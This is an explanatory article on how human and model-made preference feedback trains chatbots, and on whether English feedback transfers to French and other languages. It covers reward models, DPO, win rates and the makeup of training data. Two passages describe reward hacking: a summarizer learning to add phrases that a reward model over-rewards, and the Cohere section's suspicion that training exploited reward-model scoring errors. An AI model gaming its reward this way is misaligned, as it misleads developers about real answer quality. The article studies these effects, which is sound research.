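# Human feedback and evaluation for chatbots in French and other non-English languages

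## How human preferences train a chatbot, and where language enters

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. This first stage, called pre-training, produces a model that writes fluently but is a poor assistant. Companies then use human feedback to improve it. They show people, called raters, two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. The records of the raters' choices are called preference data. Developers also use such comparisons to judge whether one chatbot is better than another.

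Most of this judging happens in English. Whether it also improves answers in other languages affects both quality and cost, because hiring raters for every language costs much more than hiring them for English alone. Researchers use the term cross-lingual transfer when feedback in a source language, usually English, improves answers in a target language. French is a useful test because it has many speakers, a great deal of written text and much vocabulary in common with English, though it makes up a tiny part of the data used to train most models. If transfer fails in French, it is unlikely to succeed in a low-resource language, which has little text or labelled data to train on.

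### From imitation to comparison

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts (the text a user submits). The researchers then trained GPT-3, a pre-trained model, to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

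After the writing stage, the contractors ranked between four and nine candidate answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and the researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. In the last step, GPT-3 answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers without any human judgment, and training adjusted GPT-3 to produce answers with higher scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

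It worked well enough that raters preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. One of the published examples is in French. Asked for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Almost none of the feedback had been in French, so this was an early hint that the effects of training could transfer between languages. The evidence was weak because Ouyang and colleagues hand-picked the prompt, did not measure performance outside English, and noticed that InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages.

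### What a reward model learns

To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns the gap between two responses' scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first. A gap of zero gives 0.5. If response A scores 1.2 and response B scores 0.4, the gap is 0.8, and the probability that the rater prefers A is σ(0.8), or about 0.69.

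Training adjusts the reward model's scores to fit the raters' choices. For each recorded pair, the penalty (the "loss") is −log of the probability that the model had assigned to the answer the rater chose. In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the rater picks A and 1.17 if the rater picks B, so picking B changes the scores more.

The formula uses only the difference in score between answers to the same prompt. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a French prompt therefore changes no predicted choice. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state this property as a lemma in *Direct Preference Optimization*. If a reward model gives French answers an average of 2 and English answers an average of 3, the French answers aren't necessarily worse, because comparisons within a prompt don't put the two languages' scores on a common scale.

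The formula also has no term for the rater, so it treats every choice as a noisy measurement of one shared score, wherever the rater lives. Ouyang and colleagues tested part of this assumption by training reward models on the choices of some of their contractors and predicting the choices of the others. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% for the contractors used in training to 69.6% for the others. But the contractors were mostly English speakers judging mostly English text, so the small drop is weak evidence of what a French rater would prefer in French.

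### From scores to better answers

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection. The chatbot writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reuse Your Rewards* that this leaves the underlying model unchanged. It requires n answers' worth of computing for every answer delivered.

RLHF changes the model itself. Training looks for the version that maximises the average of

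r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y|x) the probability that the model in training gives to that answer, and π₀(y|x) the probability that the starting model gave it, normally the model after SFT. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and β sets its weight. Suppose β is 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of an answer that scores 1.2. The penalty is 0.5 × log 2, about 0.35, which leaves 0.85. Without a penalty the model can wander into strange text that happens to score highly, because the reward model is reliable only on answers resembling those it was trained on.

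In the exact solution to this objective, which Rafailov and colleagues use, the ideal tuned model gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). Preference training therefore reweights the answers the starting model could already write. With β at 0.5, a reward lead of 0.8 points multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by about five. If the starting model writes one idiomatic French reply for every thousand stilted ones, that lead raises the rate to about five per thousand. A smaller β would increase the effect, but would risk the drift that the penalty is meant to prevent. The effect of feedback also depends on pre-training, because a model trained on little French gives raters and reward models fewer good French answers to favour.

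Tuning can also damage skills that nobody was rating. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF lowered InstructGPT's results on several standard tests, including French-to-English translation. Mixing pre-training text into RLHF training reduced these declines, but InstructGPT still translated less well than GPT-3.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution above so that the score becomes β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to one prompt share that term, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is a loss that applies to the chatbot directly, with y⁺ for the preferred answer and y⁻ for the rejected one:

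loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

This loss trains the model to make the preferred answer more likely than it was at the start and the rejected one less likely, with the strongest push on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Once the model has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, with β again at 0.5, the loss falls to 0.41.

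Researchers on multilingual tuning still start from these two objectives, as Lin, Son and colleagues (2026) do in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*. A developer with an English reward model can use it to score French answers and test whether the scores help. DPO produces no separate reward model to reuse, so the developer has to either use French preference pairs or rely on the chatbot to apply to French what it learned from English pairs.

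### Reading a win rate and an agreement figure

Studies of feedback mostly report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. Wu and colleagues compare each tuned model with the SFT model in the same target language, so a win rate of 50% means that tuning brought no measured improvement.

That reading holds only if the judge has to choose a winner. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta reported that its largest chat model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%, so it won more often than it lost despite a win rate below 50%. The win rate rises to 52.6% if ties are excluded, or 51.8% if each tie counts as half a win. Readers need to know how ties were counted before comparing two published win rates.

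A win rate also depends on the opponent. A French model that beats its own untuned version 70% of the time has improved a lot but may still write worse French than rival models. If a model beats its untuned version 70% of the time in French and 60% in English, its French answers may still be no better than its English ones, because the untuned version may have been weaker in French.

Raters disagree, too. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and Wu and colleagues cite 63% for English in both summaries and dialogue. Raw figures like these flatter, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

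kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When raters choose between two options and each option wins about equally often, they would agree half the time by chance. Agreement of 63% therefore gives a chance-corrected score of (0.63 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.26, about a quarter of the way from chance to unanimity. On the same assumption, 72.6% gives 0.45. Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that also handles larger panels and graded scales.

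Even careful raters can have low agreement. Meta used another chance-corrected statistic, Gwet's AC2, to measure agreement on helpfulness ratings given on a seven-point scale. The values ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and were lower when the two models were close in quality. A French panel may therefore agree less than an English one simply because the responses it compared were closer in quality.

### Where language enters

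Language affects this process through the prompts, the candidate answers, the raters, the guidelines and the judge that measures success. A developer can get the language right in some of these and still get it wrong in others.

Prompts determine what the feedback is about. A set of prompts translated from English may be in good French but include questions about American tax forms and none about writing to the *préfecture*. Meta gave a similar reason in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) for avoiding machine-translated training data. It did not want to train the model only on tasks rooted in English-speaking culture.

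Raters can choose only among the answers they are shown, which limits what they can teach the model. If both candidates are in stiff French, raters can only pick the less flawed one. A common flaw is translationese, the unnatural wording typical of translated text. *À la fin de la journée*, word for word "at the end of the day", is grammatical French, but where English speakers use the phrase to mean "ultimately", a French writer would put *au bout du compte*. Meta gave translationese as another reason to avoid machine translation, but made an exception for mathematical problems, whose simple language translated well. To get better candidates, it also continued pre-training a copy of the unfinished Llama 3 on a mix that was 90% multilingual, and used this copy to collect annotations in languages other than English.

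OpenAI's raters were mostly English-speaking people in the United States and Southeast Asia. They generally skipped tasks they lacked the expertise for, but Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that some used a translation service to evaluate simple instructions in languages they did not speak. A rater working this way can check whether a recipe has the right ingredients. But the translation loses register, the level of formality, because *tu* and *vous* both become "you", and it may also smooth over clumsy phrasing.

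Guidelines are written instructions that tell raters what counts as a good answer. In their published guidelines, Ouyang and colleagues ask for answers that use clear language and don't assume "football" means American football. The guidelines don't cover forms of address, which hardly matter in English. For borderline cases, Ouyang and colleagues ask raters which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. This is a sensible test, but the result depends on what the rater expects of customer service, which differs between customers of a Parisian bank and those of a Californian start-up.

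The last step is to evaluate whether the tuning worked. This is often done by a judge model, a language model used in place of a human rater, whose errors need separate treatment. Transfer between languages adds a specific risk. If English feedback shaped both the reward model and the judge model, both may fail to penalize the same flaw in a French answer, and the win rate will rise anyway. Wu and colleagues guarded against this by using native or advanced speakers as raters, but only for some language pairs and on 100 to 250 examples per pair.

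### How much of the data is English

Llama 2's training text was 89.70% English and 0.16% French. The French share was higher for GPT-3, the base of InstructGPT, at 1.82% according to *All Languages Matter* (2023). Few developers have published such a breakdown since, so Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated the shares by having openly available models generate 100,000 passages each without a prompt and counting how many were in each language. When they tested the method on Llama 2, their estimates had rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 with the distribution Meta had published. That supports the order of the languages better than the exact percentages. Still, their estimates for French run from 0.2% to 1.6% in four widely used models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3), compared with 5.1% in Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web.

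A small share of a huge corpus can be a lot of text. *QFrBLiMa* (2026), a benchmark of Quebec French, reports that Llama 3.1 was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). If French makes up the estimated 0.2% of these, that would be about 30 billion tokens, roughly a ninth of the corpus used to train CamemBERTv2, a French-only model.

Feedback data are scarce in languages other than English. Ouyang and colleagues ran a language classifier over InstructGPT's dataset of about 110,000 entries, and it labelled 96% of them as English, though they thought the true figure might be 99% or more. That leaves at most about 4,400 entries for at least 20 other languages, including French. Meta has published the most informative figures of any large laboratory. About 82% of the human comparisons for Llama 3 were general English and about 5% were multilingual. Human annotations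 made up only 2.4% of the model's multilingual supervised fine-tuning data, which included French. The rest came from existing datasets, translated reasoning problems and answers the model had generated.

Public collections are also mostly in English. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a website where visitors question two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. Of about 240,000 votes by January 2024, 77% came from English conversations and under 2% (fewer than 4,800) from French ones. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released a million conversations from the same site and a related demonstration page. In *compar:IA*, an account of the French government's own arena, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) put the French share of that collection at 1.5% and class it with preference datasets. Zheng and colleagues, however, say it contains no human preferences,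 so the 1.5% is a share of conversations rather than of preferences. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) found that 76.3% of a sample of 600 of these conversations were in English, while English accounts for an estimated 25.9% of internet users.

| Data | English | French | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, training text | 92.65% | 1.82% | *All Languages Matter* |
| Llama 2, training text | 89.70% | 0.16% | *Llama 2* |
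| Llama 3.1, training text (estimate) | 92.3% | 0.2% | Takase and Honda |
| Qwen 3, training text (estimate) | 73.4% | 0.3% | Takase and Honda |
| Gemma 3, training text (estimate) | 74.9% | 1.6% | Takase and Honda |
| InstructGPT, feedback dataset | 96%, perhaps 99% | not published | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Chatbot Arena, votes to January 2024 | 77% | under 2% | *Chatbot Arena* |

Open datasets for the stages after pre-training can be even more lopsided. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) reports that SmolTalk, a popular one, is 99.3% English. Where American spellings or words differ from those of other varieties of English, public preference data uses the American form about 80% of the time, according to *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026). French has a similar problem with regional varieties. *QFrBLiMa* reports that nobody has measured how much Quebec French was in the training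 data of any of the models it tested.

European law has so far done little to fill the gaps. Providers of general-purpose models must now publish a summary of their training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) listed English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Basque, Breton and Korean among the languages included, but gave no percentages. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin reviewed the summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, and complained that even the existing ones were very hard to find. A list of languages does not show how many French speakers compared answers, which is the number that matters most here.

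### Three views of what to do

Researchers disagree about how much this imbalance matters and how to correct it.

- English feedback is largely enough, because the qualities that make an answer good mostly survive a change of language, and a reward model built on a multilingual base can recognise them in French, as Wu and colleagues argue.
- Training needs many languages, but models can supply the feedback, an approach behind *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024) and, more recently, *CroCo* (2026), which tunes models on their own answers without human preference labels for each language.
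- Native speakers must do the judging, because only they can reliably tell whether an answer suits the language and the people who use it, which is the case for collecting French votes as Termignon and colleagues do.

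## The case that feedback in English is largely enough

Pre-training on many languages gives a model similar internal representations of "the meeting is cancelled" and *la réunion est annulée*, so what it learns about one sentence tends to carry over to the other. Most of the qualities raters reward, such as relevance and factual accuracy, also remain when an answer is translated. A reward model that has learned from English comparisons to score a complete answer above an evasive one should therefore do the same in Spanish or French, provided its underlying model handles those languages. Wu and colleagues consider this a modest assumption, except for tasks that depend on culture.

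Since the Bradley–Terry formula compares only answers to the same prompt, an English reward model can score every French answer too low without harm, as long as it ranks the better answer higher. *CroCo* expects English reward models to transfer to other languages for this reason. A single reward model could then serve every language the chatbot speaks, a large saving over training one for each.

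Some researchers use an English reward model to score French answers, while others do all the preference training in English and expect French to improve as a side effect. More evidence supports using an English reward model, though the clearest French result comes from English-only training.

### Borrowing a reward model

In 2024 Wu and colleagues, at MIT and Google DeepMind, trained one reward model per language and used each to improve answers in every language, including its own. They tested this on summarization and dialogue. For summarization they paired mT5-XL, a multilingual model with 3.7 billion parameters, with Seahorse, a collection of summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese that people had marked as good or bad. For dialogue they paired a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with OpenAssistant, a set of conversations in English, Spanish and Russian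 with human preferences between answers.

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection with 64 candidates both generally improved the summaries. Reinforcement learning did little for dialogue, as OpenAssistant's creators had also found, so the dialogue results come from best-of-n. With best-of-n, a large version of PaLM 2 judged the summaries picked by the English reward model better than the untuned model's in 56% of cases in German and 71% in Russian, with the other three languages in between. In all five languages, the English reward model beat the native one by about 4 to 7 points.

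The obvious alternative to borrowing a reward model from another language is to translate the ratings and train a new reward model in the target language. Across all 30 pairs of different languages, win rates averaged 58.8% with borrowing and 57.5% with translating. The gap is wider for a developer who has only English ratings. The five pairs that start from English averaged 64.7% with borrowing and 58.7% with translating.

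Human raters were more reserved. Wu and colleagues report that people preferred the tuned model in up to about 70% of cases, but the highest figure, 71.4%, comes from a Spanish reward model choosing English dialogue. With an English reward model choosing Spanish dialogue, the direction that matters to most developers, the figure was 52.0%. With only 100 comparisons, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so this is not a measurable improvement. The summaries did much better. The table shows how often judges preferred the tuned model's Spanish answers to the untuned model's.

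| Spanish task and method | Raters: English reward model | Raters: Spanish reward model | GPT-4: English reward model | GPT-4: Spanish reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best-of-n | 67.4% | 69.0% | 62.7% | 59.8% |
| Summaries, reinforcement learning | 65.9% | 62.7% | 59.7% | 58.8% |
| Dialogue, best-of-n | 52.0% | 56.4% | 58.0% | 56.6% |

GPT-4 favoured the English reward model in every row, while the raters favoured it in only one. With 100 to 250 comparisons per language pair, chance could explain all of the raters' differences between the two reward models. Chance is less likely to explain the gap on Spanish dialogue, where PaLM 2 gave the English reward model 65.0% and people gave it 52.0%. The human ratings support the claim that English feedback improves Spanish summaries, but the evidence that it works better than Spanish feedback comes from judge models.

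English ratings also replaced only the Spanish ratings, not the Spanish training examples. Before using a reward model, Wu and colleagues had trained the summarizer on about 377,000 Spanish documents with Spanish summaries. When they used machine-translated examples for this step, quality fell substantially, partly because the translated texts were of a different kind (how-to articles rather than news, for instance). A developer who uses an English reward model for French still needs good French examples for supervised fine-tuning.

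### Why a foreign reward model might beat a native one

An English reward model can sometimes be a better guide to Spanish than a Spanish one, and Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because the Spanish one is easier to exploit. Suppose the Spanish summaries that raters liked happened to contain *sin embargo* ("however") more often than the rest. A Spanish reward model may learn to reward the phrase itself, and a summarizer trained with it will learn to add the phrase to raise its score. An English reward model may similarly over-reward "however", but a model writing in Spanish almost never produces that word and so cannot exploit the flaw.

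To test this, they fitted a regression that predicts a reward model's scores from the words in a summary, ignoring their order. If the words alone predict the scores well, the reward model is probably reacting to vocabulary. The words explained 65% of the variation in scores when the reward model and the text were in the same language and 63% when they were not. The difference is in the expected direction but tiny, so the borrowed reward models depend on vocabulary almost as much as the same-language ones. They also found no clear link between a tuned model's win rate and its distance from the starting model, which is where overfitting to a reward model would normally show up.

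Unequal data may explain part of the English advantage. The English reward model for summaries was trained on 14,031 ratings, and each of the others on between 7,679 and 8,741. Wu and colleagues mention that English may also have had more and better annotators. However, neither the amount of data nor similarity between languages predicts how the languages rank as sources overall. For example, under reinforcement learning, English summaries gained most from the Vietnamese reward model. French shares a lot of vocabulary with English, but these results give no reason to expect that this alone will make transfer easier.

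In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) assembled about 86,000 English preference pairs and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained a reward model on each version and tested it on a translated copy of RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known winners. With base models of 3 billion parameters, the English reward models scored on average 2.6 to 6.0 percentage points higher than those trained in the language being tested. This lead nearly disappears with the 7-billion-parameter model reported in the appendix.

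| Test language | Llama 3.2 3B, all tasks | Qwen 2.5 3B, all tasks | Qwen 2.5 7B, all tasks | Llama 3.2 3B, chat | Qwen 2.5 3B, chat | Qwen 2.5 7B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +4.3 | +2.6 | −0.9 | +7.2 | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| Italian | +6.0 | +3.2 | +0.9 | +7.6 | +6.1 | +2.2 |
| Korean | +4.3 | +4.3 | +0.6 | +0.2 | +2.3 | −4.7 |
| Chinese | +4.6 | +2.8 | +1.1 | −14.0 | −11.1 | −12.9 |

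*Lead of the English reward model over the native one, in percentage points, calculated from the scores of Hong and colleagues.*

With the 3-billion-parameter models, much of the English reward models' average lead came from reasoning tasks (code and mathematics), where they scored 3.2 to 26.7 points higher. The language of the answer matters least in these tasks. In Chinese chat, the English reward models chose the right answer only 55% to 59% of the time, not far above guessing, and using the larger model did not help.

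Hong and colleagues argue that English training wins because it does the least damage to what the base model already has. They gave each reward model the same passage in five languages and recorded its last hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the passage inside the network. They stacked the five lists into a matrix and computed its singular values σ₁ to σ₅, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of five independent directions. Their measure is the share of the largest:

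f = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄ + σ₅)

The value of f would be 0.2 if the five versions of the passage had equally strong and entirely unrelated representations, and 1 if all five had the same representation. The English reward models stayed closest to the base model's value. The Korean ones moved furthest towards 1, so the five languages had become harder to tell apart in the Korean models.

This is hard to reconcile with the simple argument for transfer. If transfer works because a model represents meaning independently of language, a value near 1 should be a good sign. Hong and colleagues treat it as a loss of detail that the reward model needs. They may be right, but they show only that reward models with more of this collapse also tend to score worse. Machine translation could have caused both, because every non-English reward model, but no English one, learned from translated text.

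Another experiment tested whether the scores were useful for training. Qwen 2.5 7B wrote four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts, a reward model picked the best and worst, and the chatbot was trained on these pairs with DPO. With the English reward model, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4o, rose by an average of 9.5 points over the four languages. In the worst case, the gain was 1.5 points smaller than with the native reward model. The size of this gap matters more to a developer than which reward model is ahead, since the English one costs nothing extra.

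### Transfer without a separate reward model

Anyone who has both a DPO-tuned chatbot π and the model it was tuned from, π₀, can rank new answers without a separate scorer. The quantity β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] from the DPO objective serves as the score, and it is high for answers that tuning made more likely. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used this score to transfer preferences from English to Spanish, Russian, German and French.

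They began with a version of Llama 3 8B trained with DPO in English only. The model wrote ten answers in the target language to each of 3,000 translated prompts. To score a French answer, they paired it with the original English prompt plus an instruction to reply in French, and subtracted a penalty for length. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt formed a preference pair. They then trained the model on all the pairs with DPO and repeated the whole process once.

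The starting model also provides a test of English-only training that includes French. GPT-4 judged the model's answers against those of GPT-4 Turbo. After DPO on English pairs, the model's win rate rose from 3.3% to 13.1% in French and from 6.3% to 17.4% in English. French therefore gained 9.8 points without any French preference pairs, compared with 11.1 points for English.

Two rounds of transfer then raised the French win rate to 21.2% and 25.4%, but part of this gain came from longer answers, which judges tend to favour. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for that tendency, rose from 11.6% to 17.1% in the first round and did not change in the second.

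Yang and colleagues compared the implicit scores with GPT-4o's verdicts on 100 pairs per language and found that keeping the prompt in English was important. For French answers, the two agreed 69% of the time when the prompt was in English and 57% when it was in French. Translating the French answer into English before scoring it lowered agreement to 48%, no better than chance. Scoring with prompts in the target language still improved French by about 4 points on the length-controlled measure after one round of training, but German hardly changed. The preferences do transfer, but the model applies them less reliably when both the prompt and the answer are in another language.

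No person judged any French in this experiment. The English pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by GPT-4, and GPT-4 also judged the results. The 9.8 points show that a preference for answers GPT-4 rates highly can transfer from English to French.

Training on tasks with a checkable answer avoids this circularity. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters on logic, arithmetic and similar puzzles in 11 languages, rewarding correct answers and, in the runs described here, reasoning in English. On the French versions of the puzzles, training in English improved accuracy by 21.8 points and training in French by 25.6, so training in English achieved about 85% of the gain. On kinds of puzzle absent from training, the gains were nearly equal (8.8 and 8.7 points). The gap was larger for Swahili, where training in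 English added 17.3 points and training in Swahili added 32.2. A puzzle has the same solution in every language, so these figures probably overstate how well a preference for a certain tone or style would transfer.

*CroCo* compares English and French preference pairs on EuroLLM, a 9-billion-parameter European model. On French tests of comprehension, knowledge and grammar, English pairs raised the average score of 52.2 by 0.2 points, and French pairs raised it by 0.6. Both gains are small, and the tests do not measure whether an answer is pleasant to read. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* addresses a separate question, arguing that adding more languages to the preference data helps further.

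### Translated tests and real votes

The most serious objection is that the native reward models learned from translated data. Hong and colleagues trained their "Spanish" reward model on machine-translated English answers and the verdicts on them, with no preferences from Spanish speakers. Translation had degraded this data, so it would have been surprising if the Spanish model had outperformed the one trained on the English original.

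The test set has the same problem. In a test translated from English, two French answers would differ only in *tu* and *vous* by accident, if at all, and the label would record which English original the rater preferred. A reward model can do very well on such a test without detecting anything that only a French reader would notice. Wu and colleagues have stronger evidence here because people rated text in each language. But a summary leaves little room to get the tone wrong, and in dialogue, where there is more room, the human result for Spanish was the disappointing 52.0%, and neither group tested French.

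Votes from real users are a better check. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) measured how often reward models agreed with visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public voting site. One of these models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was trained on preference data with only English prompts, according to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). It agreed with voters almost as often in other languages (61.7% of comparisons) as in English (62.9%).

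However, it had little accuracy to lose. A rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with voters 61.3% of the time in English and 58.0% in other languages. Similarly, in the data of Wu and colleagues, their English reward model picked the preferred Spanish dialogue answer 68.4% of the time, and a rule based on length alone did so 68.1% of the time. A preference for length is the easiest to transfer, because comparing the length of two answers requires no knowledge of French. Some of the apparent agreement about quality across languages may therefore be a shared preference for long answers.

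The results also vary by language. The Skywork model agreed with 68.8% of Korean votes and 59.7% of German ones. In Chinese it agreed with 57.2%, close to the length rule's 56.6%, while a larger reward model, Athene-RM-70B, reached 66.4% on the same votes. The Chinese votes could therefore be predicted better than Skywork predicted them, and the weakness that Hong and colleagues found in Chinese chat is probably more than a side effect of translation. There is no separate figure for French.

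Results with newer models are still inconclusive. *CroCo*, from May 2026, used a more recent Skywork reward model, again with English-only preference data, to choose among a chatbot's own answers in seven languages. In French, the tuned EuroLLM had a length-controlled win rate over its untuned version of 58.3% when judged by Qwen 3.6 and 54.4% when judged by Magistral, a model from the French company Mistral. A second chatbot, with 3 billion parameters, scored 60.1% and 53.5%.

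All four numbers, which come from open-ended requests in French, favour English feedback. But the reward model that chose the training data is built on a Qwen model, so it belongs to the same family as the judge that gave the higher figures. Magistral's lower figures could equally be explained by its lower accuracy as a judge on a multilingual test of answer pairs. No human raters took part. The gain was also small compared with the remaining gap to Gemma 3 12B, a somewhat larger model from Google. The untuned EuroLLM won at most 17% of comparisons against it in any language, and tuning improved the French figure by 2.1 points.

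Other researchers doubt that borrowed scores are good enough to train on. *CM-Align* (2025) calls them "unfaithful" and attributes low-quality preference data to them. *Relic* (2025) found that reward models trained on high-resource languages often perform unreliably in low-resource Indian languages, and *M-RewardBench* (2024) documents wider gaps between English and other languages. French has far more data than those Indian languages, and the French results so far are all positive, but they all come from models with 9 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the leading chatbots. Larger models could well strengthen the case for English feedback, since Hong and colleagues found that the choice of training language mattered less, on average, with the 7-billion-parameter model than with the smaller ones.

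A direct test in French would take little work. The collection by Wang and colleagues contains 8,063 comparisons by fluent speakers of 13 languages, about 810 of them in French. Running an English-only reward model on the French pairs would show how often it disagrees with French speakers, and reading the disagreements would show whether they concern facts or the French itself.

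## The case for training on many languages with model-made feedback

A chatbot trained only on English prompts never answers French ones during training, so training cannot correct faults that appear only in its French. Supporters of multilingual training accept that preferences transfer from English to other languages, but they think that training on those languages too would bring further improvement.

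Developers can avoid the cost of hiring raters for each language by using models to produce synthetic preference data. One or two models write the candidate answers, and another picks the better one. To add French, a developer then needs only a translation system for the prompts, a reward model and some computing time.

### Okapi's translated feedback

Okapi, a 2023 project by Viet Lai and colleagues, tried training with model-made feedback in 26 languages other than English. According to *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, they translated a large set of English instructions and had the model they were tuning answer them in each language. They then translated the answers back into English and asked ChatGPT to rank them. Lin and colleagues, who reused the data, report about 42,000 comparisons per language.

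Okapi's models performed poorly, and multilingual models without any preference training later outperformed them. The ranking method probably contributed, since ChatGPT ranked only English versions of the answers, in which a slip from *vous* to *tu* disappears.

In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, researchers at the AI company Cohere suspected that the data was at fault, not the training method. Translation had filled the data with translationese, and reusing the same material in every language had reduced its variety. They built a new dataset to test this.

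### From one language to five

The Cohere researchers took about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and machine-translated them into 22 other languages, including French. They then generated two answers to each prompt. For French, Command R+, which Cohere had trained for multilingual use, answered the French prompt in French. Command, which works mainly in English, answered the English prompt, and a translation system turned its answer into French. A Cohere reward model scored both answers, and the higher-scoring one was labelled as preferred.

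From this material they made four training sets:

- English only, with 50,000 prompts
- English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese, with 10,000 prompts each
- all 23 languages, with about 2,200 prompts each, so that the total stayed at 50,000
- all 23 languages, with 10,000 prompts each, or 230,000 in total

They used each set to tune Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, once with DPO and once with a form of RLHF called RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out). In RLOO, the chatbot writes several new answers to each prompt during training and the reward model scores them. The training signal for each answer is its score minus the average score of the others:

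signal for answer i = r(x, yᵢ) − average of r(x, yⱼ) over the other answers

The Cohere researchers had the chatbot write two answers at a time. If one French answer scores 1.2 and the other 0.4, the signals are +0.8 and −0.8, so training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. This is online training, because the chatbot learns from answers it has just written. The researchers ran DPO offline, on fixed pairs of answers written by Command and Command R+.

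GPT-4 Turbo then compared each tuned model with the untuned one on 200 prompts per language. It could declare ties, so the table gives losses as well as wins.

| Training set | DPO: wins | DPO: losses | RLOO: wins | RLOO: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only, 50,000 prompts | 43.3% | 40.6% | 46.4% | 38.9% |
| 5 languages, 50,000 prompts | 43.8% | 39.1% | 54.4% | 35.8% |
| 23 languages, 50,000 prompts | 47.0% | 37.1% | 54.0% | 38.0% |
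| 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | 50.2% | 39.0% | 53.4% | 37.0% |

*Results against the untuned model, averaged over 23 languages. The remaining comparisons were ties.*

The best evidence for multilingual training comes from languages that were absent from the training set. After English-only training with RLOO, the model won 46.3% of comparisons with the untuned model in the other 22 languages and lost 39.3%. After training on five languages, with no increase in the number of prompts, it won 54.9% in the remaining 18 and lost 35.5%. Its lead grew from 7.0 to 19.4 points. The two averages cover slightly different languages, but the lead across all 23 languages grew by a similar amount.

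The same change barely helped DPO, whose win rate in unseen languages went from 42.9% to 43.3%. The five-language DPO model averaged 43.8% over all 23 languages, against 54.4% for RLOO. DPO didn't improve much until it was trained on all 23 languages, and its answers also became longer. In a summarization test, the best DPO model averaged 234 tokens, compared with 171 for the best RLOO model and 138 for the untuned model, so length may account for some of DPO's gains.

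More languages did not always help RLOO either. Going from five to 23 languages did not improve results on general prompts, though it raised the win rate for news summaries from 65.1% to 70.7%. In the run with 230,000 prompts, quality began to fall halfway through the first pass over the data. The researchers suspect that the chatbot had learned to exploit errors in the reward model's scoring, and more languages give it more chances to do so.

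### What French gained

The French results are less encouraging. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* reports results by language only for the largest training set, where French has the smallest RLOO gain of the 23 languages. The tuned model won 49.5% of French comparisons and lost 42.5%, or 99 wins to 85 losses. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in three. DPO's French lead was smaller, at 47.0% to 43.0%.

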